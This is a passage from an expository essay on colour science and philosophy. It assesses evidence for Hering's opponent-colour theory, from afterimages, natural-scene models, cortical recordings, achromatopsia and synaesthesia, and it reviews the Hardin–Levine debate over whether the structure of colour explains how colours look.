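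Culture might also shape these judgements. Children in industrialised countries learn early that red, yellow, green and blue are primary colours, so it is hard to tell from adults there whether the brain or teaching makes these hues special. Conway, Malik-Moraleda and Gibson (2022), in *Hering's opponent-colors theory fails a key test in a non-Western culture*, tested 21 English speakers and 58 members of the Tsimane', a people of the Bolivian Amazon who have a word for red, a word that covers green, and no agreed word for yellow. Each person saw coloured chips that ran from red through orange and yellow to green, and had to pick the chip that was least red and least green.

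English speakers consistently chose yellow, while the Tsimane' chose chips from a much wider range. The two groups had similar ideas of red and green, since they most often picked the same chips as the best red and the best green. Nine of the 40 Tsimane' whose answers the researchers could compare across tasks chose a chip they had earlier called red or green, which suggests that some misunderstood the question. The groups still differed when the researchers left these nine out. Tsimane' who also spoke Spanish, and so knew a word for yellow, chose much as the other Tsimane' did.

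An earlier study by Lindsey and colleagues found that Somali speakers choose much as English speakers do. But its participants had to find a yellow that contained no red or green, and Conway and colleagues object that this requirement tells participants the answer.

Their own task also has a weakness. After each choice, the researcher asked whether the chip was red and whether it was green. Someone can truthfully answer no to both about an orange chip, because orange is not red, even if it looks reddish to them. The Tsimane' may have looked for a chip outside the two categories, while the English speakers looked for one that did not look at all reddish or greenish. The experiment shows that people in different cultures do not all settle on yellow when asked for something neither red nor green, but it is weaker evidence that yellow looks less pure to the Tsimane'.

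The same three researchers reviewed the wider evidence in 2023 and concluded that Hering's theory is wrong about both appearance and physiology. They propose instead that the retina's cone-opponent signals efficiently send information about wavelength without sacrificing fine spatial detail, and that colour categories arise later because they are useful for behaviour.

Hering's theory still has defenders, although they defend different parts of it. In *A new transformation of cone responses to opponent color responses*, Pridmore (2021) argued that it has a physiological basis, pairing L cones with yellow, M cones with green and S cones with blue. He compared 16 studies of cone responses with 15 studies of hue responses and found that their peaks lay within 3 nanometres of each other on average. The match is striking, but it does not show that the brain converts one set of responses into the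 other. Alexander Belsten, whose model appears below, defends only Hering's claim about how colours look. In Optics & Photonics News' *Why Do Humans See Color in Four Hues?* (2026), he said that Helmholtz's theory describes the retina, whereas Hering's gives "a psychological basis for describing our subjective experience of color".

### Afterimages are not Hering opposites

Someone who stares at a coloured patch and then looks at a grey one sees a different colour on the grey patch. Hurvich and Jameson explained this using Hering's processes. In their account, staring at red weakens the red response and strengthens the green one, which rebounds when the red is removed. Many textbooks still say that red leaves a green afterimage and yellow a blue one.

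Witzel (2025), in *The non-opponent nature of colour afterimages*, measured the colours people see in afterimages. In his first experiment, people stared at a colour and then chose the closest match to the afterimage from nine comparison colours. He ran it with 31 participants and 8 colours, and again with 52 participants and 24 colours. In the second, a grey disc moved around a coloured ring so that the afterimage did not fade, and participants adjusted another disc until it matched the afterimage. Ten people did this for 72 colours, and two repeated it with 72 colours from a cone-opponent space. The third experiment varied the saturation of the starting colour and tested five people with between 48 and 216 colours each.

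People described the afterimage of red as blue, of yellow as purple, of green as pink, and of blue as brown. Hering's pairs were among the worst predictors that Witzel tested. In the experiment with 31 people, the pairs' average error in hue was 34 degrees larger on the colour circle than that of a simple model in which each class of cone becomes less sensitive the more the starting colour excites it.

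In that model, a cone class's response to the grey patch is

(grey − starting colour) ÷ starting colour

where each term is the excitation of that class of cone. Suppose grey excites the S cones by 100 units. After a yellow that excites them by 50, the response is (100 − 50) ÷ 50, or +1. After a blue that excites them by 150, it is (100 − 150) ÷ 150, or about −0.33. The yellow and the blue are equally far from grey, but they leave unequal afterimages. A process that only subtracted would give +50 and −50, so the afterimages would be equal and opposite. Because of this asymmetry, afterimages cluster around three hues, one for each class of cone.

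Across the 72 colours, the model's predictions correlated with the measurements at 0.90 for the strength of the afterimage and at 0.88 for its departure from the cone-opponent hue. Witzel was one of the ten participants, but the correlations were also positive for each of the others. The model uses the cone sensitivities of a standard observer, so measuring each participant's own sensitivities might improve the fit. Afterimages no longer support Hering's physiology, but they don't count against the purity of the unique hues, because a hue could look pure whatever afterimage it left.

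### A model built from photographs

Retinal axes, hue cancellation and afterimages have failed to explain why these four colours look pure, so several researchers have looked for an explanation in the colours of the natural world. Belsten, Frady and Olshausen (2026) develop this idea furthest in *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes*. They combined 503 photographs from five collections, taken in Japan, Spain, Israel, Portugal, the United States and Australia, and left out any image with man-made objects, because people choose the colours of those objects. They then calculated how the three classes of cone would respond to each of more than 225 million pixels.

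Principal component analysis turned these responses into a light-dark axis and two cone-opponent axes, as it had in earlier work. Belsten and colleagues then stretched the axes so that the colours varied equally along all three. On these axes, colours that followed a bell curve would form a round cloud with grey at the centre. Most pixels were nearly grey, but strongly saturated colours were much more common than a bell curve would predict, especially in certain directions. The longest tail pointed towards red, with no tail as long on the opposite side.

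The model describes each colour as a sum of amounts along a few fixed directions. For a colour x, directions a₁ to aₘ and amounts s₁ to sₘ, it looks for the amounts that make this quantity as small as possible:

E = ½ |x − (s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + sₘaₘ)|² + λ(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ), with no amount below zero

The first term is the error, the squared distance between the colour and its description. The second is the total of the amounts, weighted by λ. The task is like walking from grey towards the colour, moving only along the permitted directions and trying to end close to the colour without walking far.

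The model never describes a colour as both reddish and greenish, because combining opposite directions adds unnecessary length. Suppose a colour lies 3 units towards red, and green points the opposite way. The colour can be reached with 3 units of red, or with 4 units of red and 1 of green, which total 5. The same reasoning holds for the learned pairs, although they, like human unique hues, do not point in exactly opposite directions.

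Belsten and colleagues also adjusted the directions to minimise the average E over all the colours. The directions move towards the long tails, where they shorten the total distance most. If a colour lies 3 units towards red and 4 units towards a yellow at right angles to that red, reaching it takes 7 units along those two directions, but only 5 along a direction that points straight at it. Such a direction is useful if many strongly saturated colours lie that way.

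The number of directions, m, is up to the researchers. It cannot be less than four, because three directions cannot reach every colour if the amounts are never negative. They tried four to eight:

| Number | Directions that the model settled on |
|---|---|
| 4 | red, yellow-green, and a black and a white that both lean towards blue |
| 5 | red, yellow-green, blue, black, white |
| 6 | red, yellow, green, blue, black, white |
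| 7 | red, yellow, green, blue, white, brown, dark blue or purple |
| 8 | red, yellow, green, blue, black, white, brown, violet |

When the model has six directions, they correspond broadly to Hering's six elementary colours and form three pairs of mutually exclusive colours. They describe the photographs with less error and smaller amounts than six directions along the cone-opponent axes, or than black and white with teal, lime, orange and purple. Rotating the four hues around the colour circle increases E. The model also uses red and blue for a wider range of hues than green and yellow, as people did in an earlier experiment.

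### Does choosing six build in the answer?

The model is partly circular. An extra direction can never make the smallest possible E larger, because the model can leave it unused, so the equation gives no reason to stop at six. Belsten and colleagues single out six because it matches the unique hues and is the only number they tried that gives three exclusive pairs. Those are the facts the model is meant to explain, and using them to choose six means it cannot explain why there are six elementary colours and not five or eight.

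The particular six directions the model finds are a real result, because they could have been three hues, white, black and brown, in which case white would have had two opposites. Red, yellow, green and blue also remain when the number of directions rises to seven or eight. But brown and violet then join them with equal status, whereas Hering regarded violet as a mixture of red and blue. The photographs give some support to the idea that the four unique hues are useful directions, but much less to the idea that every other hue is a mixture of them.

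The angles between hues also depend on how Belsten and colleagues stretched the axes. Because people's unique hues vary so much, the researchers compared only the broad arrangement. They left out one large collection of images because its statistics differed substantially from the rest, and they do not know why it differed. The six-direction pattern appeared in each of the five collections separately, so it is less likely that one odd set of photographs produced it.

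It is also unclear whether the brain does anything like this. The model treats each pixel alone, ignoring shapes and edges, and nobody has found cells tuned to its six directions. The Tsimane' results are another difficulty, because if natural scenes make yellow special, people who live in a forest should single it out at least as readily as people who live in cities. None of the photographs came from the Amazon, so training the model on scenes from there would test whether it still settles on yellow.

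## What does the cerebral cortex add?

Signals from the retina enter the cerebral cortex at the primary visual cortex (V1), at the back of the head. Processing in the eye does not explain two facts about colour appearance. The cone totals at one spot do not determine which colour a person sees there, as Hering's example of black ink in sunlight shows, and the cone-opponent axes do not match the hues that look pure. If neurons explain either fact, most of them are probably in the cortex.

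### From V1 to the colour patches

Many cone-opponent cells in the retina compare L-cone signals from the centre of a small area with M-cone signals from the ring around it. Such a cell responds to red light in the centre with green light around it. But as Akins (2001) points out in *More Than Mere Coloring*, it also responds when red light covers the whole area or when a white spot falls on the centre, so its response alone is not enough to tell whether two neighbouring regions differ in colour.

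Double-opponent cells in V1 do make that comparison. They subtract the cone-opponent signal of one region from that of its neighbour:

response = (L − M in the centre) − (L − M in the surround)

Suppose L−M is 40 for a tomato and −10 for the leaves around it. The cell subtracts the leaves' value from the tomato's, so its response is 50. If the light becomes redder and adds 20 to both values, the cell subtracts 10 from 60 and the response is still 50. A real change in the light multiplies cone signals instead of adding to them, so the cancellation is less exact. But the cell still responds mainly to the difference between tomato and leaf, and much less to the colour of the light that falls on both.

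Cells beyond V1 respond to narrower ranges of hue than cells in V1, and their preferred hues are more varied, according to the review in Mehrani, Mouraviev and Tsotsos (2020), *Multiplicative modulations enhance diversity of hue-selective cells*. Macaques have millimetre-sized patches called globs in and around area V4. Many cells in the globs keep the same preferred hue whether the colour is light or dark, and neighbouring cells tend to prefer similar hues. In people, area hV4 and its neighbour VO1 respond strongly to colour. Goddard and Mullen (2025), in *Temporal Evolution of Color Representations Measured with Magnetoencephalography*, describe further colour-responsive areas towards the front of the brain, some next to areas that respond to faces, places and objects.

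Wade, Augath and colleagues (2008), in *fMRI measurements of color in macaque and human*, found strong colour responses on the upper surface of the macaque visual cortex, but the same images produced responses mainly on the underside of the human visual cortex. A recording from a monkey's V4 is therefore good evidence about what neurons can do with colour, but weaker evidence about what a particular part of the human brain does.

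### Colour constancy and the dress

A tomato looks red at noon, at dusk and under a tungsten bulb, although it sends different light to the eye each time. This stability is called colour constancy. Zeki, Cheadle and colleagues (2017), in *The Constancy of Colored After-Images*, demonstrated a version of it with boards of coloured paper, a method they took from Edwin Land. They lit each board with three projectors, for long, middle and short wavelengths, and adjusted them until a green, a yellow, a magenta and a blue patch all sent similar light to the eye. Each patch kept its own colour among its neighbours, although it would have looked white or light grey if seen alone.

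The cone signals from the board with the green patch show how this is possible:

| | L | M | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green patch | 0.684 | 0.530 | 0.134 |
| Average of the patches around it | 0.638 | 0.177 | 0.064 |
| Patch divided by surroundings | 1.07 | 2.99 | 2.09 |

The patch excited the L cones more than the M cones, which by itself does not indicate green. But compared with its surroundings, it excited the M cones three times as much and the L cones about equally. Neurons that compare regions could use these ratios to distinguish a green surface in reddish light from a grey one in white light.

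Zeki and his colleagues also asked six people to stare at the central patch for 30 seconds and report the afterimage. Its colour was roughly complementary to the colour they had seen in 86 per cent of trials, but in only 56 per cent for the blue patch. Zeki and colleagues concluded that afterimages arise in the brain after colours do, and not from tired cones. That seems to contradict Witzel's later finding that a model of cone adaptation predicts afterimages well, but the table suggests that adaptation in the eye followed by comparison in the cortex would produce the same result. If each cone class loses sensitivity in proportion to how strongly the board excited it, then on a white screen the M signal from the centre will be about a third of the M signal from the surroundings, while the L signals will be nearly equal. The centre should therefore look reddish, as people reported.

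In February 2015 a photograph of a striped dress spread around the world because some people saw it as blue and black and others as white and gold. People who disagreed were often looking at the same screen. The usual explanation is that the photograph gives few clues about the lighting. If a viewer's visual system treats the dress as standing in bluish shadow, it attributes the blue to the light and the fabric looks white. If it treats the light as warm, the fabric looks blue. (The real dress was blue and black.)

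The same light from the photograph of the dress gave two people different colour experiences, presumably because their brains processed it differently. A physicalist can therefore easily accept the case, even though it might look like evidence that colours are private. The difference in processing explains why one viewer sees white and another sees blue, which the cones' responses do not explain, but it doesn't explain what either experience is like.

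### Finding brain activity that matches a colour experience

Suppose a patch of cortex becomes active whenever someone sees red. The activity may simply correlate with the experience, as activity in the L cones usually does. A stronger claim is that the activity produces the experience, in which case switching it on should make the person see red in the dark. A further claim is that the activity explains the quality of the experience, so that someone who understood the activity would know why it goes with the look of red and not green. Reports that scientists have found "where colour is in the brain" often don't distinguish between these claims.

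In *Methodological foundations for locating the neural correlates of low-level visual experience*, Kozuch and Kok (2026) set out a method for testing the correlations. They describe an experience as a map that assigns a hue and a brightness to each region of the visual field, and they describe the activity of a group of neurons in the same terms. If the two descriptions don't match, those neurons cannot be the basis of the experience. For example, if someone sees red on the left and yellow on the right, neurons that represent green on the left are ruled out. Neurons that pool light over half a square degree are also ruled out if the person sees detail five times finer. Neurons that match the experience remain candidates, but the match does not prove that they are its basis.

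Bohon, Hermann and colleagues (2016) tested whether hues that look more different also produce more different neural responses in *Representation of Perceptual Color Space in Macaque Posterior Inferior Temporal Cortex*. They analysed recordings from 300 glob cells and 181 cells between the globs, made while two macaques viewed 45 hues at each of three luminances. For each pair of hues, they compared the difference in each group's response pattern with the angle between the hues in CIELUV, a colour space designed so that equal distances look roughly equally different. The correlation was between 0.68 and 0.72 for the glob cells and between 0.43 and 0.56 for the cells between the globs. The glob responses also formed a separate ring of hues for each luminance, so cells like these could distinguish orange from brown, which has the same hue but is darker than its surroundings.

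This is weak evidence that the globs are where seen colours are represented, because Bohon and colleagues ran the same test on simulated cells from the relay between eye and cortex and got correlations of 0.83 to 0.96. The simulated cells had an advantage, since their responses lacked the random variation of real ones, but there is also a mathematical reason for the high correlations. If equal numbers of cells prefer each end of two axes at right angles, and each cell's response varies with the cosine of the angle between a hue and the cell's preferred hue, then the correlation between the responses to any two hues is the cosine of the angle between them. Similar hues therefore automatically get similar responses. Almost any orderly code for hue will pass this test, including codes that nobody regards as the basis of experience.

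A test that only some visual areas pass would provide stronger evidence. Brouwer and Heeger (2009), in *Decoding and Reconstructing Color from Responses in Human Visual Cortex*, scanned people's brains with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen. They then used a computer program to identify the colour each person was looking at. The program succeeded with activity from V1, V2, V3, V4 and VO1, but not from several other visual areas, including one that specialises in motion. It did best with V1. But the main pattern of activity followed perceptual colour space, with the most similar colours producing the most similar responses, only in V4 and VO1. Brouwer and Heeger inferred that the cortex transforms the colour code between V1 and V4.

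Decoding accuracy is a poor guide to where experience arises. A program could read the colour of a light from the cones, or even from a spectrometer. Studies also differ on which brain areas give the most accurate decoding. *Representation of Cone-Opponent Color Space in Macaque Early Visual Cortices*, an imaging study, reports better decoding in V4 than in V1 in every monkey. How well an area's activity matches perceptual colour space is more informative, although this too is a correlation.

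Goddard and Mullen used magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields, to follow the responses over time. Eight people each completed more than 3,800 trials with 14 hues at three luminances. The data correlated with all three models of how the responses should differ, which were based on cone signals, hue and colour categories. The part that each model alone could explain changed over time, with responses first clustering into broad groups of similar hues and then separating within them. Whether people were comparing exact colours or categories made little difference. This is some evidence that grouping by hue does not depend on a naming task, but participants attended to colour in both tasks.

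Activity in a brain area might match what people see only because they are preparing to report it. Kozuch and Kok suggest checking for this by comparing scans made with and without a report. If colour can be read from the front of the brain only when people have to report it, that activity probably reflects the reporting. Xu (2025), in *Probing the Representational Geometry of Color Qualia*, used scans of this kind, in which 20 people either just looked at nine colours or judged how similar each was to the one before. Xu compared the pattern of similarities in their brain activity with the patterns in 31 artificial vision models. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average score was 0.020 without the task and −0.010 with it. Xu concluded that the models match pure perception better, and 28 of the 31 did score higher without the task. But both averages are so close to zero that the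 main finding is how little the models resemble the scans. Xu also used activity from the whole brain, so the comparison cannot show which area matches the experience.

Even a perfect match between neural activity and experience would leave the quality of the experience unexplained, because of how scientists assign colours to neurons. Kozuch and Kok count activity as representing red if red things cause it. "Red" neurons therefore match an experience of red because red things, such as tomatoes, cause both. If tomatoes gave someone the experience other people have of limes, the same neurons would still count as representing red, and scientists using this method would still find a match. Kozuch and Kok acknowledge that a complete account of the neural basis of consciousness might not solve the hard problem.

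### Losing colour, and seeing it without light

To find out whether the cortex produces colour experience, researchers need cases in which a change to the cortex changes the experience. Damage to the underside of the brain, towards the back, can cause cerebral achromatopsia, or cortical colour blindness. People with this condition describe the world as grey, dirty or washed out, although their cones may work normally. Akins describes one patient who called a yellow sample pink "because it is a lightish color", and said that bananas were green because most plants are.

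The loss can be uneven. A patient known as M.S., who had damage on both sides of the brain, reported that the world looked grey and could not distinguish any two colours of equal brightness. Charles Heywood and colleagues showed him a checkerboard of grey squares with one red square among them. He could find the red square if it was strongly saturated and the greys were similar, but not if the greys varied widely, which suggests that he saw the red only as a difference in brightness. But he could trace a green cross with his finger even when the greys varied widely. He could also point out the individual squares in the cross, though they were no larger or more saturated than single squares he could not find. And he could see movement when only colour revealed it.

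M.S.'s case is good evidence that normal colour experience requires the damaged tissue, or nerve fibres that pass through it. The case does not show that the tissue produces colour experience by itself, since destroying the cones would also make the world look colourless.

Electrical stimulation provides a more direct test. In 2008 Dona Murphey, Daniel Yoshor and Michael Beauchamp studied a patient who had an electrode over a colour-responsive region on the underside of the brain. The region responded most strongly to blue-purple images. When the researchers passed a current through the electrode with no image present, the patient saw blue-purple. This strongly suggests that activity starting in the cortex, rather than with light entering the eye, can produce a colour experience. It does not show that activity at that site alone is enough, because a current also affects the neurons connected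 to it. The study also involved only one patient.

Because the researchers knew which images normally activated the site, they could predict which colour the patient would see, which is more than a correlation provides. But someone who knew only how the neurons were firing, and not the images or the patient's report, would have no obvious way to tell that the experience was blue-purple rather than orange. So far, stimulation gives much stronger support to the claim that activity produces colour experience than to the claim that activity explains the quality of that experience.

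### Colours that digits evoke

People with grapheme-colour synaesthesia see or strongly associate a particular colour with each letter or digit, so a grey 4 might always be bright blue. Their reports are very consistent, but so would be the reports of someone who had memorised a list of pairings. In *Pupil size reveals the perceptual quality and effortless nature of synesthesia*, Strauch, Leenaars and Rouw (2026) looked for a bodily sign of the colour experience. Pupils shrink in bright light and, to a lesser extent, when something only looks bright. If synaesthetes really see the colours, their pupils should be smaller when a grey digit evokes a light colour than when it evokes a dark one.

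The experiment had three groups of 16 people: synaesthetes, non-synaesthetes who had to choose a colour for each digit, and a group who just looked at the digits. Each digit appeared for four seconds, and people in the first two groups then used sliders to set the hue, saturation and lightness of its colour. Synaesthetes' pupils were smaller for digits they associated with lighter colours (p = 0.004), particularly when they had rated the association as strong. In the group who had to choose a colour, lightness had no detectable effect on pupil size (p = 0.544).

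Finding an effect in one group but not in another does not show that the groups differ. When Strauch and colleagues tested the difference directly, it was not significant (p = 0.342). It became significant when they took into account how strong people said each association was (p = 0.021), but a larger sample would be useful.

Imagining something bright also shrinks the pupil, so the synaesthetes may have imagined the colours rather than seen them. Real coloured discs affected their pupils after about 330 milliseconds, and synaesthetic colours after about 870. Strauch and colleagues argue that the difference, minus the time needed to recognise a digit, is too short for deliberate imagery. They add that the pupils of people who had to make up a colour widened faster, a sign of mental effort that was absent in synaesthetes. Both points are evidence against deliberate imagery, but weaker evidence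 against a quick, involuntary image that builds on years of practice with the same ten digits.

The study gives good reason to think that something about the synaesthetic colour is perceptual, at least for lightness. It does not measure hue, since a person whose 4 is blue and a person whose 4 is an equally light red should show the same pupil responses. The study's claim that pupils reveal the "qualia" of synaesthetic colour along the brightness axis is reasonable in the thin sense of the word. But the result does not support qualia in the thick sense, because a quality that anyone can detect with an eye tracker is not, in that respect, private.

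### Colour vision does more than show colours

Most of this research assumes that the job of colour vision is to make things look coloured, so there should be a place in the brain where colour processing finishes and produces the colours we see. Akins disagrees. She thinks colour vision evolved mainly because differences in wavelength help animals to see objects, and that seeing their colours is a secondary use of the same information.

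She gives the example of a leopard moving through grass. The moving patches of light and dark could come from the leopard, or from the shadows of leaves passing over something still. The difference in wavelength between the leopard and the grass moves with the leopard, whereas moving shadows carry no such difference. Experiments from the 1990s found that colour helps people see motion when brightness is ambiguous, and that it can reveal depth in displays where brightness does not. Colour constancy may partly be a by-product of the same work. In a room with red curtains and red wallpaper, the eye adapts to the red they share, which makes the curtains easier to distinguish from the wall but makes their colour look less accurate.

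On this view M.S. had lost some uses of wavelength and kept others, rather than having a damaged colour centre that still worked a little. Tracing a cross requires only a continuous border, but reading a number made of separate coloured dots, which M.S. could not do, requires the visual system to group the dots by colour first. Akins suggests that there may be no single area that represents each shade, and that the brain may work out an object's colour only when needed, from information it has already gathered for other purposes. The glob recordings, which came later, make an orderly map of hue in the cortex more plausible than she allowed, but they do not show that the other uses of colour depend on such a map.

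In *Colour vision and seeing colours*, Davies (2018) reaches a related conclusion by a philosophical argument. Davies holds that an animal has colour vision if and only if it has colour constancy. Constancy depends on how well the animal's visual system can distinguish surfaces by how they reflect light, and one kind of illumination from another. Two creatures that are equally good at this have the same colour vision, but one might see a rainbow as bands of red, yellow, green and blue while the other sees no bands. Seeing colours as members of categories is therefore not part of colour vision.

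Some people come close to this. Davies describes patients who can still tell colours apart normally but have great difficulty sorting them into categories. Researchers have found colour constancy in honeybees, goldfish, butterflies and hawkmoths, but there is little convincing evidence that animals other than birds divide colours into categories. The first step is the weakest, because vision scientists usually credit an animal with colour vision if it can distinguish wavelengths, whether or not it has constancy. Davies replies that readers who reject this step should still accept that colour constancy does not require categories, which seems right.

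If Akins and Davies are right, colour vision does not exist to produce colour qualia. It has other uses, such as finding the leopard and recognising a surface in a new light, so one cannot argue that qualia are needed to give it a purpose. The thick sense of "qualia" is also open to doubt. Akins suggests that the experience of one exact shade of blue may combine several processes that can be separated, so people could be wrong to think of it as a single simple quality. If they are wrong, they do not know their qualia as directly as the tradition says.

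Akins's main evidence for this is the case of M.S., which can be interpreted differently. She assumes that the green cross must have looked different from the grey squares in some way that belongs to normal colour experience. But M.S. may have seen only the cross's outline, with the inside and outside looking the same in quality, or he may have guided his finger using information that never became conscious.

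Neither argument rules out qualia in the thin sense. Davies shows at most that a creature could have colour vision without seeing the categories red and green, and that creature might still experience a tomato and a lime differently. When several processes together produce an experience, it is still like something for the person who has it.

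## Does explaining how colours resemble one another explain how they look?

Levine found it as easy to imagine the look of red accompanying the neural processes for seeing green as those for seeing red. The philosopher C. L. Hardin thought this was easy only because Levine had not described either set of processes in detail. People can also imagine that heat is a fluid, as the physicist Sadi Carnot once supposed, but on Hardin's view only while the details stay vague. Once physicists had worked out the properties of matter, it became clear that no such fluid was possible. Hardin suspected that exchanging red and green would also become hard to imagine once scientists had described the neural processes in detail, and he thought that colour science had started to do this.

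### Hardin's argument

Hardin developed his argument in a 1987 paper, *Qualia and Materialism*, and in his 1988 book *Color for Philosophers*. Unwin (2011), in *Why Do Colours Look the Way They Do?*, describes the facts about colour on which it depends. The argument has five steps:

1. Colours have an internal structure. Red, yellow, green and blue look pure, while other hues look mixed. No hue looks both reddish and greenish. Red and yellow look warm, and green and blue look cool. People can distinguish more steps between red and blue than between yellow and green.
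2. This structure is essential to colours, so nothing that lacked it could be colour.
3. Hering's opponent processes have a matching structure. A pure hue activates one process and a mixed hue activates two. No process can be excited and inhibited at once, which rules out reddish green. Excitation may also go with warm hues and inhibition with cool ones.
4. The structure is lopsided, so there is only one way to pair the hues with the neural states.
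5. A colour's place in the structure therefore explains how it looks, and the neural account of one colour would not fit another.

The claim that structure is essential comes from Hardin's *Are 'Scientific' Objects Coloured?* (1984). Hardin imagines someone using a device that produces one wavelength at a time. When asked for a green that is neither yellowish nor bluish, she sets it to about 503 nanometres, but she has no idea what to look for when asked for an orange that is neither reddish nor yellowish. Hardin also argues that if there were reddish greens, people could get from red to green by small steps without passing through yellow or blue, and the hues would no longer form a single circle.

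Hardin thought that nothing could be identical with colours unless it had a matching structure, but he did not think such a structure was enough to identify colours with something physical. In 1998 he illustrated this by replacing red and green in Levine's example with red and orange. A good neural account of orange should have two processes where the account of red has one, so the two accounts could not be swapped. Hardin conceded that neuroscientists might never find such a difference, and that nobody had yet fully met the challenge posed by swapping red and green.

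### Clark's map of colours

The philosopher Austen Clark gave a more exact version of the idea in *A Theory of Sentience*. He groups lights that a person cannot tell apart over repeated trials and treats each group as one point. He then arranges the points using judgements about which colours are more alike. In an earlier book, which Unwin quotes, Clark compared this with reconstructing a map of the United States from a table of the distances between its cities.

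On Clark's map, only a colour's relations to other colours identify it. Red is the complement of green, makes orange when combined with yellow, and is more like orange than blue. Since the same kind of description identifies green, yellow and the rest, Clark can replace all the names with variables:

There are x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ and x₅ such that x₁ is the complement of x₂, x₁ combined with x₃ makes x₄, x₁ is more like x₄ than x₅, and so on.

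Red is whatever fills the place of x₁. The description mentions no particular light, because no light looks pure green to everybody. It can still apply to everyone with normal colour vision, since some light looks pure green to each of them.

Suppose the full description is lopsided, and neuroscientists find brain states related to one another in the way it specifies. Clark concludes that an experience of red is then the brain state that fills the place of x₁ in the description. This would close Levine's gap, because the identity would follow from the findings and nobody would have to add it as a brute fact.

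The conclusion does not follow from the shape alone. The points of a lopsided structure can be paired with those of a matching structure in only one way, but two different things can still have the same structure. A map of Britain, for example, fits the coastline in only one way but is still a different thing from the coastline. A dualist could say that experiences and brain states are also different things arranged in the same pattern. Clark could reply that he is describing relations that hold only between experiences. But then scientists would have to know that brain states are experiences before they could establish that brain states stand in those relations and not merely in similar ones.

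Clark says that his theory of sensing does not explain consciousness, so he leaves open why colours look any way at all. Unwin adds that if a person could have a physical duplicate that had no experiences, the duplicate would produce the same data as the person in every experiment on telling colours apart.

Clark's description of colours also has to mention how they combine, because similarity alone does not show that red is pure and orange is mixed. Orange lies between red and yellow on the hue circle, but red lies between orange and purple in the same way.

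### Why there is a pure yellow but no pure orange

Hardin explained this difference with two signals, each of which combines the outputs of all three cone classes:

red-green signal = (L + S) − M

yellow-blue signal = (L + M) − S

A positive red-green signal stands for red and a negative one for green. A positive yellow-blue signal stands for yellow and a negative one for blue. Hardin said that at 580 nanometres the red-green signal is zero and the yellow-blue signal is strongly positive, so the light should look pure yellow.

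We can illustrate this with the invented absorption figures from the discussion of the cones, if we multiply the M output by 1.5 in the red-green signal. Each light below has 1,000 photons.

| Wavelength | L | M | S | L + S − 1.5M | L + M − S | Predicted look |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 nm | 10 | 10 | 100 | 95 | −80 | reddish and bluish |
| 550 nm | 100 | 100 | 0 | −50 | 200 | greenish and yellowish |
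| 580 nm | 90 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 150 | yellow only |
| 630 nm | 40 | 10 | 0 | 25 | 50 | reddish and yellowish |

An orange light makes both the red-green signal and the yellow-blue signal positive. Setting the red-green signal to zero leaves only yellow, and setting the yellow-blue signal to zero leaves only red. Every combination that gives orange therefore includes both red and yellow. Hardin held in his 1988 book that a pure orange is impossible, not merely unknown (quoted in Byrne 2002, *Tye on Color and the Explanatory Gap*). If the brain used these two signals, that would explain why nobody has ever seen a pure orange.

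Without the weight of 1.5, the red-green signal would be 30 at 580 nanometres and zero at 550, so the model would put pure yellow at the wrong wavelength. If researchers measured the weight in neurons, the model would predict which light looks pure yellow, but if they chose it to fit people's reports of pure yellow, the model would only describe those reports.

The explanation also assumes that one active signal goes with a simple look and two go with a mixed look. Someone who knew only about the neurons might have expected yellow to look mixed, since its signal adds the outputs of two cone classes. A scientist could also describe the same brain states by the sum and the difference of the red-green and yellow-blue signals. An orange with equal red and yellow signals would then have only one nonzero value, and pure yellow would have two. Hardin's explanation therefore needs evidence that the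 brain itself treats red-green and yellow-blue as the basic signals.

### What Horst thinks the science explains

Horst accepts that opponent processing explains why there is a pure yellow and no pure orange, and he counts this as a fact about experience. But he thinks the explanation works only if we assume that certain brain states go with certain experiences, and nobody has explained why they do.

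He compares this with a generous act. If someone is generous by writing a cheque to a charity on 31 December, the generous act took place on that date. But writing a cheque does not by itself make anyone generous, since the person may only want to pay less tax. In the same way, if people see colours by means of a process with a certain structure, their colour experience has that structure too, but it does not follow that the process explains why they have the experience.

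Horst thinks explaining how we tell colours apart is different from explaining how they look. Once cells respond differently to two lights, it makes no sense to ask how the cells distinguish them, because distinguishing them is just responding differently. But we can still ask why things look red when cells fire in a certain way. In Horst's example, a scientist knows exactly which brain states red and green things produce in a woman with red-green colour blindness. The scientist still could not tell from this whether those things look to her as red looks to other people, as green does, or like neither.

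Horst agrees with Clark that relations to other colours are the best way to pick out a colour experience, but denies that they are all there is to it. This is the main point in dispute, because explaining red's place among the colours fully explains red only if red is nothing more than that place.

### Levine's cool red

Levine replied to Hardin in a 1991 paper, *Cool Red*. According to Unwin, Levine's main point was that an asymmetry between two colours does not explain how either looks. Even if the structure has one place for a warm hue and another for a cool one, we would still want to know why the warm place contains red and not some other warm quality.

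Levine also argued that we can conceive of a cool red, a colour that keeps what is distinctive about red but lacks its warmth. If he is right, warmth accompanies red but is not part of it, so Hardin's structure leaves out the quality that needed explaining.

Hardin thought that "cool red" made no sense. Unwin (2012), in *The Language of Colour*, agrees that removing the warmth from red would leave "only half a colour", and that adding coolness to what is left would give a hue nobody can imagine. What people can imagine is weak evidence either way. It would help to know whether red really looks warm or only reminds people of fire.

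The evidence on whether people innately associate colours with warmth is mixed. In an unpublished study by Katra and Wooten, ten people rated eight colour samples for warmth. They largely agreed, and on average rated orange warmest and blue coolest. Ou and colleagues had 14 British and 17 Chinese participants rate 20 colours on ten scales. The two groups differed over which colours were tense or relaxed and which they liked, but not over which were warm. But Morgan and colleagues found that young children are less inclined to associate red with warmth, which suggests that people learn the association. Unwin replies that an innate connection might take time to develop. That is possible, but agreement between British and Chinese adults is not evidence against learning, because fire and water look much the same in both countries.

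Levine's main point holds even if warmth is part of how red looks and no red could be cool. Yellow is warm too, so warmth cannot be all there is to how red looks.

### Unwin's proposal: connections without reduction

Levine and Hardin both assume that a successful explanation would derive the look of red from facts about the brain. Unwin thinks this is too much to expect. Chemists can derive facts about carbon from physics because a carbon atom is just an atom with six protons. Nobody needs to explain why it has six and not seven, since an atom with seven would be nitrogen. But when people are told that someone sees red whenever their brain is in a certain state, they want to know why that state goes with seeing red.

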